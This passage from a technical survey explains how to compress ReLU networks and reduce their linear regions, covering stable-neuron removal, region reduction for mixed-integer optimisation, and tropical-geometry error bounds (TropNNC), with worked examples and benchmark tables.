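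Similar activation patterns don't guarantee similar affine maps, since one unit with large weights can change the map substantially. Cheng and colleagues cite the final model's good predictions as evidence that the network is approximately affine within each regime. This evidence is indirect, and comparing the affine maps within each regime would test the claim directly.

A new input does not have to belong to a single regime. The method compares its pattern $s$ with the typical pattern of each regime and computes weights $\pi_k(s)$ that add up to 1. For a numerical output, the prediction is a weighted average of the $K$ linear models:

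$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(s)\,(w_k\cdot x + b_k).$$

The weights depend only on the activation pattern of the wide network, so they are constant within each of its activation regions. The surrogate is therefore affine on each region, but its affine map can differ from one region to the next. It has only $K$ distinct maps if, for each input, all the weight is on a single regime. Cheng and colleagues sharpen the weights during training to approximate this case. The prediction can still jump wherever the pattern changes.

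They also train a logistic regression, the "explanatory gate", to predict the regime directly from the input. It mainly serves to explain why an input belongs to a regime, but one version of the method also uses it to assign inputs, with comparable performance. If this version always chose the most likely regime, it would have at most $K$ regions, each convex because it would be the set of inputs where one linear score is highest. For tabular data, it would also work without either network. That would solve two of the problems with Aletheia's merged regions, though the jumps would remain.

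Cheng and colleagues report accuracy competitive with that of similar methods on tabular and image data. For images, the linear models use features from convolutional layers, so the result is not a $K$-piece affine function of the original pixels. They also note that increasing $K$, the number of regimes, can improve the approximation but makes a small change to an input more likely to move it to another regime and change its explanation.

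## Reducing regions by removing and merging neurons

Merging regions after listing them leaves a set of formulas, and choosing which formula applies to an input usually still requires the original network. Removing or merging neurons instead produces another ReLU network, which is continuous, has convex activation regions and works without the original. One such edit can remove many regions, because the boundary where a neuron switches on or off usually separates many pairs of neighbouring regions. However, the same edit can change the function in all of those regions.

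### Exact removal of stable neurons

If a stable neuron is always off over the domain, its output is zero and we can delete it. If it is always on, the ReLU does nothing, and the neuron passes on an affine function that the next layer could compute itself. The first unit of the example $f$ is always on over $[0,3]$, so there

$$f(x) = x - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.2),$$

with two ReLUs and a direct connection from input to output.

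An ordinary layered network has no direct connections of this kind. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam, 2019) gives an early algorithm that does not need them. It deletes the neurons that are always off. Among the always-on neurons of a layer, it looks for one whose weights are a linear combination of the others' weights. If $w_3 = 2w_1 - w_2$, for example, the third neuron's output is twice the first's minus the second's, plus a constant, so the algorithm adjusts the outgoing weights of the first two neurons and the next layer's biases, then deletes the third. If all the neurons left in a layer are always on, the layer is an affine map and the algorithm merges it into the next layer.

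None of these changes removes a region from the domain, because the boundary of a stable neuron lies outside the domain or at its edge. An exact edit can remove a region only if the network is redundant, as it was when we added two cancelling units to $f$. Merging those two units gives one neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, and deleting it removes the boundary at $x=2$. In most other cases, removing a boundary that crosses the domain changes the function.

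Exact removal shrinks the network by an amount that depends on the input domain. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units in four layers on MNIST, then restricted every pixel to values between 0 and some maximum, where a maximum of 1 allows every possible image.

| Largest pixel value | Units always off | Units always on | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 458 |
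| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 15 | 1 |

On the smallest domain every unit is stable and the whole network is a single affine map.

To prove that a neuron is stable, we need bounds on its input. Interval arithmetic computes them with little computation by multiplying the range of each output in the previous layer by its weight and adding up the extremes. These bounds are often loose because the outputs may not reach their extremes at the same input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both range from 0 to 1 on $[-1,1]$, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum, although the sum is $|x|$, which never exceeds 1.

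Computing a neuron's exact range takes two mixed-integer programs. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) replace the programs for all neurons with a single one. Disproving a neuron's stability is easier than proving it, because it takes only one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off. Their algorithm therefore first runs the training images through the network and rules out every neuron that appears in both states. A solver then searches for inputs that put as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet seen for that neuron. Once it proves that no such input exists, the neurons that remain are stable. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, the median speedup over the previous method was 183-fold.

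The networks in these tests had two layers of 100 to 800 neurons each, or up to five layers of 100. After ordinary training, almost nothing could be removed. More could be removed after training with $\ell_1$ regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When sufficiently large MNIST classifiers were trained with as much regularisation as they could take without losing accuracy, Serra and colleagues could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. The size of a connection's weight was a poor guide to whether it could be removed. Exact removal deleted some connections with weights so large that pruning by size would reach them only at the 99th percentile.

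A quicker test is to call a neuron stable if it never switches between active and inactive across the training images. On average, 32% of the neurons in the MNIST classifiers looked stable by this test, and the test images made only about 1% of those switch. However, the test images resemble the training images, so some of these neurons may still switch elsewhere in the domain. This matters when a proof or an optimisation problem covers the whole domain.

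### Neurons that are almost always on

Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, also remove neurons that are usually, but not always, on. They measure each neuron's activation rate, the share of sample inputs that turn it on. If the rate is above a threshold, they replace the neuron with the affine function it computes when it is on. For an input that would have turned the neuron off, the replacement outputs a negative number instead of zero.

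A shortcut connection carries this affine function from the layer before the neuron to the layer after it. If these layers have widths $a$ and $b$, the shortcut needs $ab$ weights however many neurons it replaces, while each removed neuron saves $a+b+1$ parameters. Removing $n$ neurons therefore saves space only if

$$n > \frac{ab}{a+b+1}.$$

Between two layers of 100 neurons, this means removing at least 50. The algorithm leaves a layer unchanged if it has too few candidates.

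Dobler and Lemmerich first looked for neurons that were provably linear. They found none in 61 networks, each with five hidden layers and at least 124,000 parameters, and each trained on a different classification task. However, they counted a neuron only if its weights and bias were all non-negative and its inputs could not be negative. This criterion misses neurons that have some negative weights but are still always on, which the search by Serra and colleagues would find.

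Using activation rates instead of proofs shrank most of the 61 networks to a quarter of their size with no loss of test accuracy, but some lost up to 50 percentage points. Two other networks, with about 38,000 and 2.8 million parameters, shrank by about 10% with no change in performance and by up to a third with a small increase in loss.

Replacing a neuron in this way removes its boundary, so it should usually reduce the number of regions. Dobler and Lemmerich did not count regions or measure fidelity to the original network. The activation rate does not measure how far below zero a neuron's input falls, so it can be a poor guide to the error. For example, the second unit of $f$ is on for two thirds of $[0,3]$. Replacing it with $x-1$ leaves two regions but raises the output at $x=0$ from 0 to 0.5. That error is ten times the worst-case error of $g$, which also has two regions.

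### The region-reduction method

Plate and colleagues (2026) designed the method specifically to reduce the number of regions. It needs a trained network and a domain but not the training data. It draws a probe sample of inputs from the domain (between 20,000 and 200,000 in their tests) and records every neuron's input and output for each sampled input. After deleting the neurons that are provably always off, it takes three steps.

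1. Turn off neurons that are almost always off. A neuron qualifies if it is on for at most 10% of the sample. The method lowers its bias until even its largest input in the sample is just below zero, then deletes it. If the shift would exceed 30% of the range of the neuron's inputs in the sample, the method leaves the neuron alone.
2. Merge neurons with similar outputs. Two neurons in the same layer qualify if the correlation between their outputs is at least 0.99 and if, for at most 5% of the sample, one is on while the other is off.
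3. Turn on neurons that are almost always on. A neuron qualifies if it is on for at least 90% of the sample. The method raises its bias until it is on for the whole sample, subject to the same 30% limit. The neuron stays in the network but no longer needs a switch in a mixed-integer program.

Shifting the bias moves a neuron's boundary out of the sampled part of the domain, and merging replaces two nearly identical boundaries with one.

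Each shift changes the outputs of the layer, so the method corrects the next layer to compensate. If $\Delta h$ is the average change in the outputs over the sample and $W$ contains the next layer's weights, the new biases are

$$b \leftarrow b - W\,\Delta h.$$

Suppose a network on $[0,3]$ contains the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.8)$ with outgoing weight $w$. The neuron is active for about 7% of evenly spread inputs, and its average output is about 0.0067. The method deletes the neuron and adds $0.0067w$ to the next bias, which keeps the average input to the next layer the same. The error in that input is only about $0.0067|w|$ wherever the neuron was inactive. The error is largest at $x=3$, where the neuron's output was 0.2, and the bias correction reduces it only from $0.2|w|$ to about $0.193|w|$.

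To merge neuron $j$ into neuron $i$, the method approximates $h_j$ by $\alpha h_i + \beta$. With $h_i$ and $h_j$ as the lists of the two neurons' outputs on the sample, and bars for averages,

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle h_i, h_j\rangle}{\|h_i\|^2}, \qquad \beta = \bar h_j - \alpha\,\bar h_i.$$

It adds $\alpha$ times the outgoing weights of neuron $j$ to those of neuron $i$, moves the constant $\beta$ into the next layer's biases, and deletes $j$.

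The second and third units of $f$ have a correlation of 0.995 on $[0,3]$, but their states differ for 6.7% of the inputs, so the 5% limit prevents the merge. With a limit of 10%, which Plate and colleagues also tried, the result would be

$$x - 0.925\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 0.0135.$$

This function has two regions and a worst-case error of 0.072, compared with 0.05 for $g$. (The 5% limit follows the paper's description in words. Every pair of neurons satisfies the printed formula, which only requires both ReLU outputs to be at least zero.)

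Plate and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying 192 combinations on ten networks, looking for a small mean squared error against the original network and a large reduction in size. The ten networks came from the same four applications as the later tests, so the thresholds may work less well on other applications.

In an example network with two hidden layers and random weights, the region count falls from 107 to 75 after the first step, to 65 after merging and to 44 after the last step. The final network still reproduces 99.8% of the variance in the original's outputs ($R^2 = 0.998$). In trained networks the reduction is much smaller, at 16% to 18%.

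The method gives no bound on the worst-case error, unlike some methods that cluster neurons. It also depends on how well the probe sample covers the domain. Plate and colleagues note that this may limit its use for networks with many inputs.

### Encoding a ReLU in a mixed-integer program

The main use that Plate and colleagues have in mind is optimisation over a trained network. Let a neuron have input $t$, output $y$ and a switch $s$ that is 0 or 1. Given bounds $L \le t \le U$, with $L$ negative and $U$ positive, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

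$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le t-L(1-s),\qquad y\le Us.$$

With $L=-1$ and $U=2$, these are the constraints given earlier for the second unit of $f$. $L$ and $U$ are called big-M coefficients. Any valid bounds give the same exact solutions, but tight bounds usually let the solver finish sooner.

The reason is that a solver can rule out groups of switch settings without trying each one. It first solves a relaxation, an easier problem in which each switch can take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation gives a limit on how good the true optimum can be. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen switch fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, solves the relaxation of each, and repeats. It can discard a case, with all the regions in it, as soon as the limit for that case is no better than a solution it already has.

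In the relaxation, $y$ can be as large as

$$\frac{U(t-L)}{U-L}.$$

At $t=0$ the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach 0.67 with bounds of $-1$ and $2$, and 6.7 with bounds of $-10$ and $20$. Wider bounds make the limits less informative, so the solver can discard fewer cases. This is a serious problem in deep networks because bounds from interval arithmetic typically grow exponentially with depth. Bound tightening reduces the problem by solving two linear programs per neuron to find its smallest and largest input over the relaxation of the earlier layers.

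Fixing switches can also change the problem slightly. The third step of region reduction fixes the neuron's switch at 1, which forces $y=t$ and therefore $t\ge 0$. This excludes any input outside the probe sample that would turn the neuron off. Replacing the ReLU with the identity function would avoid this, but Plate and colleagues fix the switch because common software is designed for layers with a single activation function.

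### Minimising the peaks function

The peaks function is a standard test function of two variables with several hills and valleys. Plate and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons to approximate it, then used the solver Gurobi to find each network's minimum. They compared region reduction with two other methods. One removes the 20% of neurons with the smallest weights in each layer, then briefly trains the resulting "pruned" network on the original network's outputs. The other trains a "student" network of the same size as the pruned one from scratch to copy the original.

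The table shows averages over five networks. The error of the minimum is relative to the known minimum of the peaks function.

| Network | Regions | $R^2$ | Solving time | Solving time with tightened bounds | Error of minimum | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without regularisation* | | | | | | |
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | 146.5 s | 49.3 s | 0.4% | – |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 49.3 s | 20.3 s | 0.3% | 2.7 s |
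| Pruned | 5,154 | 0.8642 | 31.7 s | 10.0 s | 21.2% | 91.5 s |
| Student | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 20.6 s | 5.9 s | 0.6% | 764.8 s |
| *With $\ell_1$ regularisation* | | | | | | |
| Original | 8,560 | 0.9998 | 10.2 s | 3.3 s | 0.4% | – |
| Region-reduced | 7,045 | 0.9859 | 10.4 s | 1.6 s | 0.8% | 2.5 s |
| Pruned | 4,232 | 0.8748 | 24.9 s | 8.2 s | 2.9% | 110.5 s |
| Student | 5,422 | 0.9995 | 20.0 s | 4.1 s | 0.6% | 1,587.1 s |

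Here $R^2$ measures task accuracy on test data, not fidelity to the original network. The two should be close because the original networks match the peaks function almost perfectly. The region-reduced networks have a lower average $R^2$ mainly because the thresholds were too permissive for some individual networks.

Without regularisation, region reduction cut the solving time to a third and found the minimum as accurately as the original did. The student had fewer regions, higher fidelity and a shorter solving time than the region-reduced network, but training it took more than five times as long as solving the original problem. With tightened bounds for both, the student saves about 14 seconds per problem, so it would take more than fifty problems on the same network to recover the training time.

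Tightening the bounds of the original network, without changing its function or regions, also reduced the solving time to 49.3 seconds. Region reduction achieved the same gain with the solver's default bounds. Since region reduction computes the tightened bounds anyway, it is fairer to use them for both the original and the reduced network. Region reduction then saves a further 29 seconds, a speedup of about 2.4 times.

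### Region count and solving time

Plate and colleagues argue that the number of regions strongly affects how long optimisation takes, but their results suggest that it is not the main factor. The regularised original network has 27% more regions than the unregularised one, yet the solver takes only 10 seconds on the first and 147 on the second. Fewer regions go with shorter solving times among the four unregularised networks, but with longer times among the four regularised ones, where the pruned network has the fewest regions and takes the longest.

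In an earlier study, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons to approximate three functions of two variables. They trained others with dropout, which turns off random neurons during training and makes a network more redundant. The table shows how each technique changed the networks and the solving time, with $\lambda$ as the strength of regularisation. A value of 1 means no change, except in the column for stable neurons, which gives the change in percentage points.

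| Technique | Regions | Width of the bounds | Stable neurons | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation, $\lambda=10^{-3}$ | 0.28 | 0.009 | +38 | 0.03 |
| Regularisation, $\lambda=10^{-5}$ | 0.82 | 0.05 | +12 | 0.11 |
| Regularisation, $\lambda=10^{-6}$ | 1.09 | 0.13 | +15 | 0.21 |
| Regularisation, $\lambda=10^{-7}$ | 1.00 | 0.26 | +21 | 0.28 |
| 10% dropout | 4.10 | 12.8 | −20 | 5.8 |
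| Bound tightening | 1.00 | 0.54 | +6 | 0.57 |
| Rescaling the weights | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.94 |

The two weakest levels of regularisation left the number of regions nearly unchanged or slightly higher, but cut the solving time by more than 70%. Bound tightening also shortened the solving time without removing any regions. Dropout quadrupled the number of regions and made solving almost six times slower, but it also made the bounds almost 13 times wider, so either change could have caused the slowdown. The times cover only problems that the solver finished within 300 seconds both with and without the technique. They probably understate the benefit of regularisation, because the solver did not finish many of the unregularised problems.

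Narrow bounds alone are not enough either. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. This made the bounds 61% narrower but saved only 6% of the time. Rescaling multiplies $t$, $y$, $L$ and $U$ by the same factor, so the relaxation is no tighter relative to the neuron's actual outputs.

Lastrucci, Karia and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, tested pruning on more than 1,000 networks and found that it made optimisation over them between ten and 10,000 times faster, with larger gains for more complex networks. They attribute the speedup to smaller problems, fewer switches and tighter bounds, and do not list the number of regions as a cause. In their analysis, removing weights tightens the bounds, and this effect accumulates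 from layer to layer, so deep and narrow networks benefit most.

The number of regions may still matter when everything else is equal. But region reduction also removes neurons and fixes switches, so we can't tell from its speedups how much comes from having fewer regions. A controlled test would reduce the number of regions while keeping the bounds and the number of switches the same.

### Chemical processes and aviation fuel

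The 2026 paper by Plate and colleagues also covers networks that stand in for three chemical processes. Reverse water-gas shift turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, gasification breaks down biomass into gases, and Fischer–Tropsch synthesis turns such gases into hydrocarbons, including kerosene. The networks have two to seven inputs and four, six or eight hidden layers of 30 neurons. The task was to find the operating conditions that produce the most of a desired product.

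Compression made the biggest difference for the largest networks trained without regularisation. The table shows how many of five such networks, each with eight layers, the solver could optimise within two hours.

| Process | Original | Original with tightened bounds | Region-reduced | Pruned | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-gas shift | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gasification | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
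| Fischer–Tropsch | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Tightened bounds alone matched region reduction on the peaks function, but not on gasification. For gasification, compressing and optimising a region-reduced network with tightened bounds took 53 seconds on average, while the original networks with tightened bounds were still unsolved after two hours. Plate and colleagues don't report region counts for these networks, so the speedup can't be linked to the number of regions.

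Regularisation during training was even more effective. Gurobi solved the regularised eight-layer gasification networks in 19 seconds on average without compression, and these networks were almost as accurate as the unregularised ones. Regularisation is probably the first thing to try if the network can still be retrained, while region reduction is more useful when the network is already fixed.

Plate and colleagues evaluated the solutions with the original network. For water-gas shift and gasification, the average loss in the objective was below 1% with every compression method. The loss was larger for Fischer–Tropsch. With six regularised layers, solutions from the region-reduced networks were 6.6% worse on average, but only 0.3% worse when the solver used tightened bounds on the same networks. Presumably these surrogates have several nearly equal optima, some of which are much worse when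 evaluated with the original network.

The last test combines all three processes in a model of aviation fuel production. The goal is to choose which processes to use and how to run them at the lowest total cost within limits on emissions. Apart from the networks, the model has 5,325 continuous variables, 45 on/off variables and 2,656 constraints. The networks are smaller than in the earlier tests, with one or two hidden layers. The one-layer networks have 200 neurons in total and add 200 on/off variables.

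Plate and colleagues solved 14 scenarios, with Gurobi's bound tightening turned on for every network. For the regularised networks, region reduction cut the solving time by about 40% with one hidden layer and 50% with two, based on the geometric means of the solving-time ratios. The arithmetic means fell less, from 91 to 66 seconds and from 113 to 70 seconds respectively. On average, the costs found were within 0.3% of the reference solutions, which came from the regularised original networks with one layer.

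The pruned networks had 20% fewer neurons than the originals but made the problem harder to solve. The solver took almost three times as long with the regularised one-layer versions and finished none of the scenarios with the two-layer versions. Plate and colleagues suggest that large errors make the constraints harder to satisfy.

Region reduction made two problems infeasible despite its smaller errors. Duguet and colleagues warned that this can happen when a surrogate appears in a constraint. The likely cause is the Fischer–Tropsch network, which predicts what fraction of the product each hydrocarbon makes up. These fractions must sum to one, and the model computes the last fraction as whatever remains. Even with a small average error, the network can predict slightly too much of the others, so that the last fraction would have to be negative and no solution exists.

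### Searching with the surrogate and checking with the network

If the surrogate appears only in the objective, we can use it to suggest inputs and then evaluate them with the original network. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (Pham, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this with pruned networks. The solver tries to maximise the pruned network's output. Whenever it finds a new candidate input, the algorithm computes the original network's output for it and keeps the best result. The surrogate's error can make the search less effective, but the value reported for the chosen input is always exact.

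They tested the method on 180 networks with random weights, between 100 and 10,000 inputs, and two to five hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons. They pruned each network by setting its smallest weights to zero, without retraining. The direct search on the original network and the search through the pruned one each had a time limit of ten minutes. With 95% of the weights removed, searching through the pruned network led to a better solution than the direct search for 80% of the networks with layers of 200 neurons, but for only 33% of those with layers of 50. It also did better for 82% of the five-layer networks and 24% of the two-layer ones.

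A rough surrogate is therefore most helpful when the original problem is too hard to solve directly. However, the method cannot prove that the best input found is the true optimum. Even solving the pruned problem to optimality guarantees nothing about the original network without a bound on the worst-case error between the two networks.

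## Compressing a network by approximating its polytopes

Region reduction and pruning do not bound the worst-case error. Tropical geometry gives such a bound for networks with one hidden layer. It represents each neuron as a line segment and the network as two polytopes, so compressing the network means approximating these polytopes with simpler ones. The bound holds for every input in a ball, but it is often much larger than the true error. For deep networks the bound is too loose to use, and the evidence that the method works on them comes from accuracy tests on image classifiers.

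### Neurons as line segments

Tropical algebra replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition. A polynomial in this algebra is a maximum of affine functions, so it is convex and piecewise affine. In *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved that ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the functions that are differences of two such polynomials. The restriction to integers loses little generality, because fractions can approximate any weights and multiplying by a common denominator turns the fractions into integers.

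With one hidden layer, we find the two convex functions by sorting the neurons by the sign of their output weights. The example $f$ is $p-q$, with

$$p(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad q(x)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.2).$$

A neuron $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x+b)$ corresponds to the line segment from the origin to the point $|c|\,(a,b)$. The two neurons of $q$ give segments that end at $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.6)$. Adding each point on one segment to each point on the other gives a thin parallelogram $Q$ with corners $(0,0)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$, $(0.5,-0.6)$ and $(1,-1.1)$. A sum of line segments, such as $Q$, is called a zonotope.

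Each point $(s,t)$ of $Q$ stands for the affine function $sx+t$, and $q$ is the largest of these functions at every input:

$$q(x)=\max_{(s,t)\in Q}\,(sx+t).$$

A corner always attains the maximum. Three of the corners give the pieces of $q$, which are $0$, $0.5x-0.5$ and $x-1.1$. The fourth corner, $(0.5,-0.6)$, lies directly below $(0.5,-0.5)$, so its affine function is never the largest.

So only corners on the upper side of the zonotope matter. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of these corners for $m$ segments is at most the maximum number of regions for one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. With fewer segments, the network has fewer neurons, which lowers this maximum and usually the number of regions.

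### The Hausdorff bound

To find the Hausdorff distance between two shapes, take each point of either shape and measure how far it is from the nearest point of the other. The largest of these distances is

$$H(P,\tilde P)=\max\Big\{\max_{u\in P}\min_{v\in\tilde P}\|u-v\|,\ \max_{v\in\tilde P}\min_{u\in P}\|u-v\|\Big\}.$$

Misiakos, Smyrnis and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Approximation Based on Hausdorff Distance of Tropical Zonotopes*, were the first to bound a network's error by a distance of this kind. Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026), in *TropNNC*, sharpened the result. If the convex functions $p$ and $\tilde p$ have polytopes $P$ and $\tilde P$, then

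$$\max_{\|x\|\le r}|p(x)-\tilde p(x)|\ \le\ \sqrt{r^2+1}\;H(P,\tilde P).$$

The proof is short. At an input $x$, some corner $(s,t)$ of $P$ gives $p(x)=s\cdot x+t$. The nearest point $(\tilde s,\tilde t)$ of $\tilde P$ is at most $H$ away, and $\tilde p(x)$ is at least $\tilde s\cdot x+\tilde t$. So

$$p(x)-\tilde p(x)\ \le\ (s-\tilde s)\cdot x+(t-\tilde t)\ \le\ H\,\|(x,1)\|,$$

and the length of $(x,1)$ is at most $\sqrt{r^2+1}$. Swapping the two functions gives the other direction. For a whole network $p-q$, the errors of the two parts may add up, so the bound is $\sqrt{r^2+1}$ times $H(P,\tilde P)+H(Q,\tilde Q)$.

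The surrogate $g$ has the same $p$ as $f$, so $H(P,\tilde P)=0$. Its other polytope $\tilde Q$ is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1.1)$, which is a diagonal of $Q$. The other two corners of $Q$ lie about 0.034 from this diagonal. With $r=3$ the factor is $\sqrt{10}$, so the bound is about 0.11. The true worst-case error is 0.05.

Misiakos and colleagues measured distances only between corners. The nearest corner of $\tilde Q$ is 0.71 away from $(0.5,-0.5)$, so their version of the theorem gives a bound of 2.2 for the same surrogate.

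### The TropNNC algorithm

TropNNC needs only the network's weights, whereas the merging step in region reduction compares neurons' outputs on sampled inputs. For a network with one output and a target of $K$ neurons, TropNNC works as follows.

1. Compute each neuron's segment $|c|\,(a,b)$ and separate the neurons with positive output weights from those with negative ones.
2. Divide each of the two groups into $K/2$ clusters with k-means.
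3. Replace each cluster by a single segment, the sum of the segments in it.
4. Turn each new segment $(\tilde a,\tilde b)$ into a neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde a\cdot x+\tilde b)$ with output weight 1 or $-1$, depending on its group.

For $f$ and $K=2$, the positive cluster contains only the first unit. The negative cluster contains the other two, and their sum is

$$0.5\,(1,-1)+0.5\,(1,-1.2)=(1,-1.1).$$

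The new network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.1)$, which is exactly $g$.

The earlier algorithm of Misiakos and colleagues replaces a cluster with its average instead of its sum. In the example, it would give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.1)$, which equals 2.05 at $x=3$, where $f$ is 1.1. Averaging two identical neurons halves their combined contribution.

Merging is exact when the segments in a cluster are parallel, as with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$. Neurons with parallel segments switch at the same place. If the segments are nearly parallel, the boundaries nearly coincide, and merging removes the thin regions between them, as it does with the middle region of $f$.

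Fotopoulos and colleagues prove that the compressed network's output $\tilde v$ satisfies

$$\max_{\|x\|\le r}|v(x)-\tilde v(x)|\ \le\ \sqrt{r^2+1}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big\{\|c_i(a_i,b_i)\|,\ \delta_{\max}\big\},$$

where $n$ is the original number of neurons and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from a segment's endpoint to the average of its cluster. In the example $\delta_{\max}=0.05$ and every segment is longer than that, so the guarantee is $\sqrt{10}\times 3\times 0.05$, or about 0.47. The corresponding guarantee for the averaging algorithm is about 4.3. When the clusters become tighter, the new guarantee shrinks towards zero, but the old one does not.

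The guarantee is small only if the network has many nearly duplicate neurons. A large layer can lose neurons even without them. For sums of $N$ ReLUs with positive output weights that add up to 1, and with inputs and weights on a fixed scale, *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a constant fraction of the neurons can go at the cost of an error of order

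$$N^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d}}.$$

With one input this rate is $N^{-2}$, the same as for approximating a smooth curve. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image it is almost exactly $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes about four times as many neurons.

### Where the slack comes from

The Hausdorff bound for $g$ is about twice the true error, entirely because of the size of the ball. The error peaks at $x=1.1$, where $(x,1)$ has length 1.49. Multiplying this length by the Hausdorff distance gives exactly 0.05, which is the true error, so the bound is exact on $[-1.1,1.1]$. Extending the ball to $r=3$ raises the bound to 0.11 but does not increase the error.

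We can recover part of this loss by shifting the input. If we measure $x$ from the middle of $[0,3]$, a ball of radius 1.5 covers the domain, and the bound falls to 0.084. For images the factor is much larger. A ball that contains every MNIST image has a radius of 28 if it is centred on the black image, and 14 if it is centred on the uniform mid-grey image.

The algorithm's own guarantee is looser still because it uses the spread of the worst cluster for every neuron. In the example, it adds 0.05 for the first neuron even though the algorithm leaves that neuron unchanged. The proof still works with each neuron's own distance to its cluster's average, which lowers the guarantee from 0.47 to 0.32.

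Treating $p$ and $q$ separately can overestimate the error by much more. Suppose we add the cancelling pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ to $f$ and then remove it. The function never changes, but each polytope loses a segment of length $\sqrt5$ when the pair is removed, so both Hausdorff distances are $\sqrt5$ and the error bound is about 14. A small bound proves that a surrogate is good, but a large one may only mean that the two polytopes changed in ways that cancel.

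A user could avoid some of the slack by computing the Hausdorff distance instead of using the guarantee, but this is hard when there are many inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is W[1]-hard in the dimension, so any exact algorithm probably has a running time whose exponent grows with the number of inputs. The largest distance from a point of $P$ to $\tilde P$ is zero exactly when $\tilde P$ contains $P$, so this half of the Hausdorff distance is at least as hard to compute. The guarantee uses distances to cluster averages, which take very little computation.

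*On Finding the Closest Zonotope to a Polytope in Hausdorff Distance* (2024) gives an algorithm that minimises this distance directly by repeatedly moving the zonotope's segments in directions that reduce it. Pruning ReLU networks is one of its motivations.

### The choice of domain

Fotopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the basic algorithm fails far from the origin:

$$v(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

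The segments end at $(-1,5)$, $(1,5)$ and $(1,0)$. Reducing them to two merges the first two, which are closest together, and gives $10+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The error of this approximation grows without limit outside $[-5,5]$. If the clustering ignores the biases, it merges the last two instead and gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+5)$, which is exact outside $[-5,5]$. Fotopoulos and colleagues prefer this version and ignore the biases when clustering in some of their experiments.

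On $[-5,5]$, however, the first surrogate has no error, because both merged neurons are stable there and their outputs sum to 10. The second surrogate is off by 2.5 at $x=-2.5$. Its worst-case error is smaller only if the domain extends more than 7.5 from the origin, so ignoring the biases may make a surrogate worse on a small domain.

### Several outputs

A network with several outputs has two polytopes for each output, and the polytopes share the directions of their segments. For example, two neurons might have input weights and biases $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with output weights 3 and 5 for the first output and 4 and 2 for the second. Merging them into one neuron would require the segment $(3,5)$ for the first output and $(4,2)$ for the second. These segments point in different directions, but a neuron has only one set of input weights, so its segments for both outputs must point in the same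 direction.

TropNNC starts from the average direction, $(0.5,0.5)$, and adds up the output weights to get 8 and 6, so the new segments end at $(4,4)$ and $(3,3)$. It then adjusts the output weights and the input weights in turn to bring the segments closer to the ideal ones. Here the sum of squared distances falls only from 4 to 3.91, the smallest possible value. Before merging, the algorithm clusters the neurons by their output weights as well as their input weights and biases.

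Mixed signs cause another difficulty, because a neuron may raise an output that the rest of its cluster lowers, and the merged neuron can only do one or the other. The error bound for several outputs therefore adds the full length of each such neuron's segment. Fotopoulos and colleagues prove this bound for a variant that fixes the signs at the start, and note that in practice the number of these neurons is not negligible.

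The theory also covers smooth activation functions, but with a looser bound. GELU, which many language models use, differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, so the bound grows by 0.17 times the sum of the absolute output weights. For 1,000 neurons with output weights of 0.1 and a single output, this adds 17 to the bound.

### Many layers

TropNNC compresses a deep network one hidden layer at a time, from input to output. The error from compressing one layer passes through all the later layers, so the error bound includes the product of the norms of their weight matrices. The bound also includes the norms of the earlier layers' matrices, because they determine how large the compressed layer's inputs can be. If each of ten matrices can double the length of a vector, the product of their norms is 1,024.

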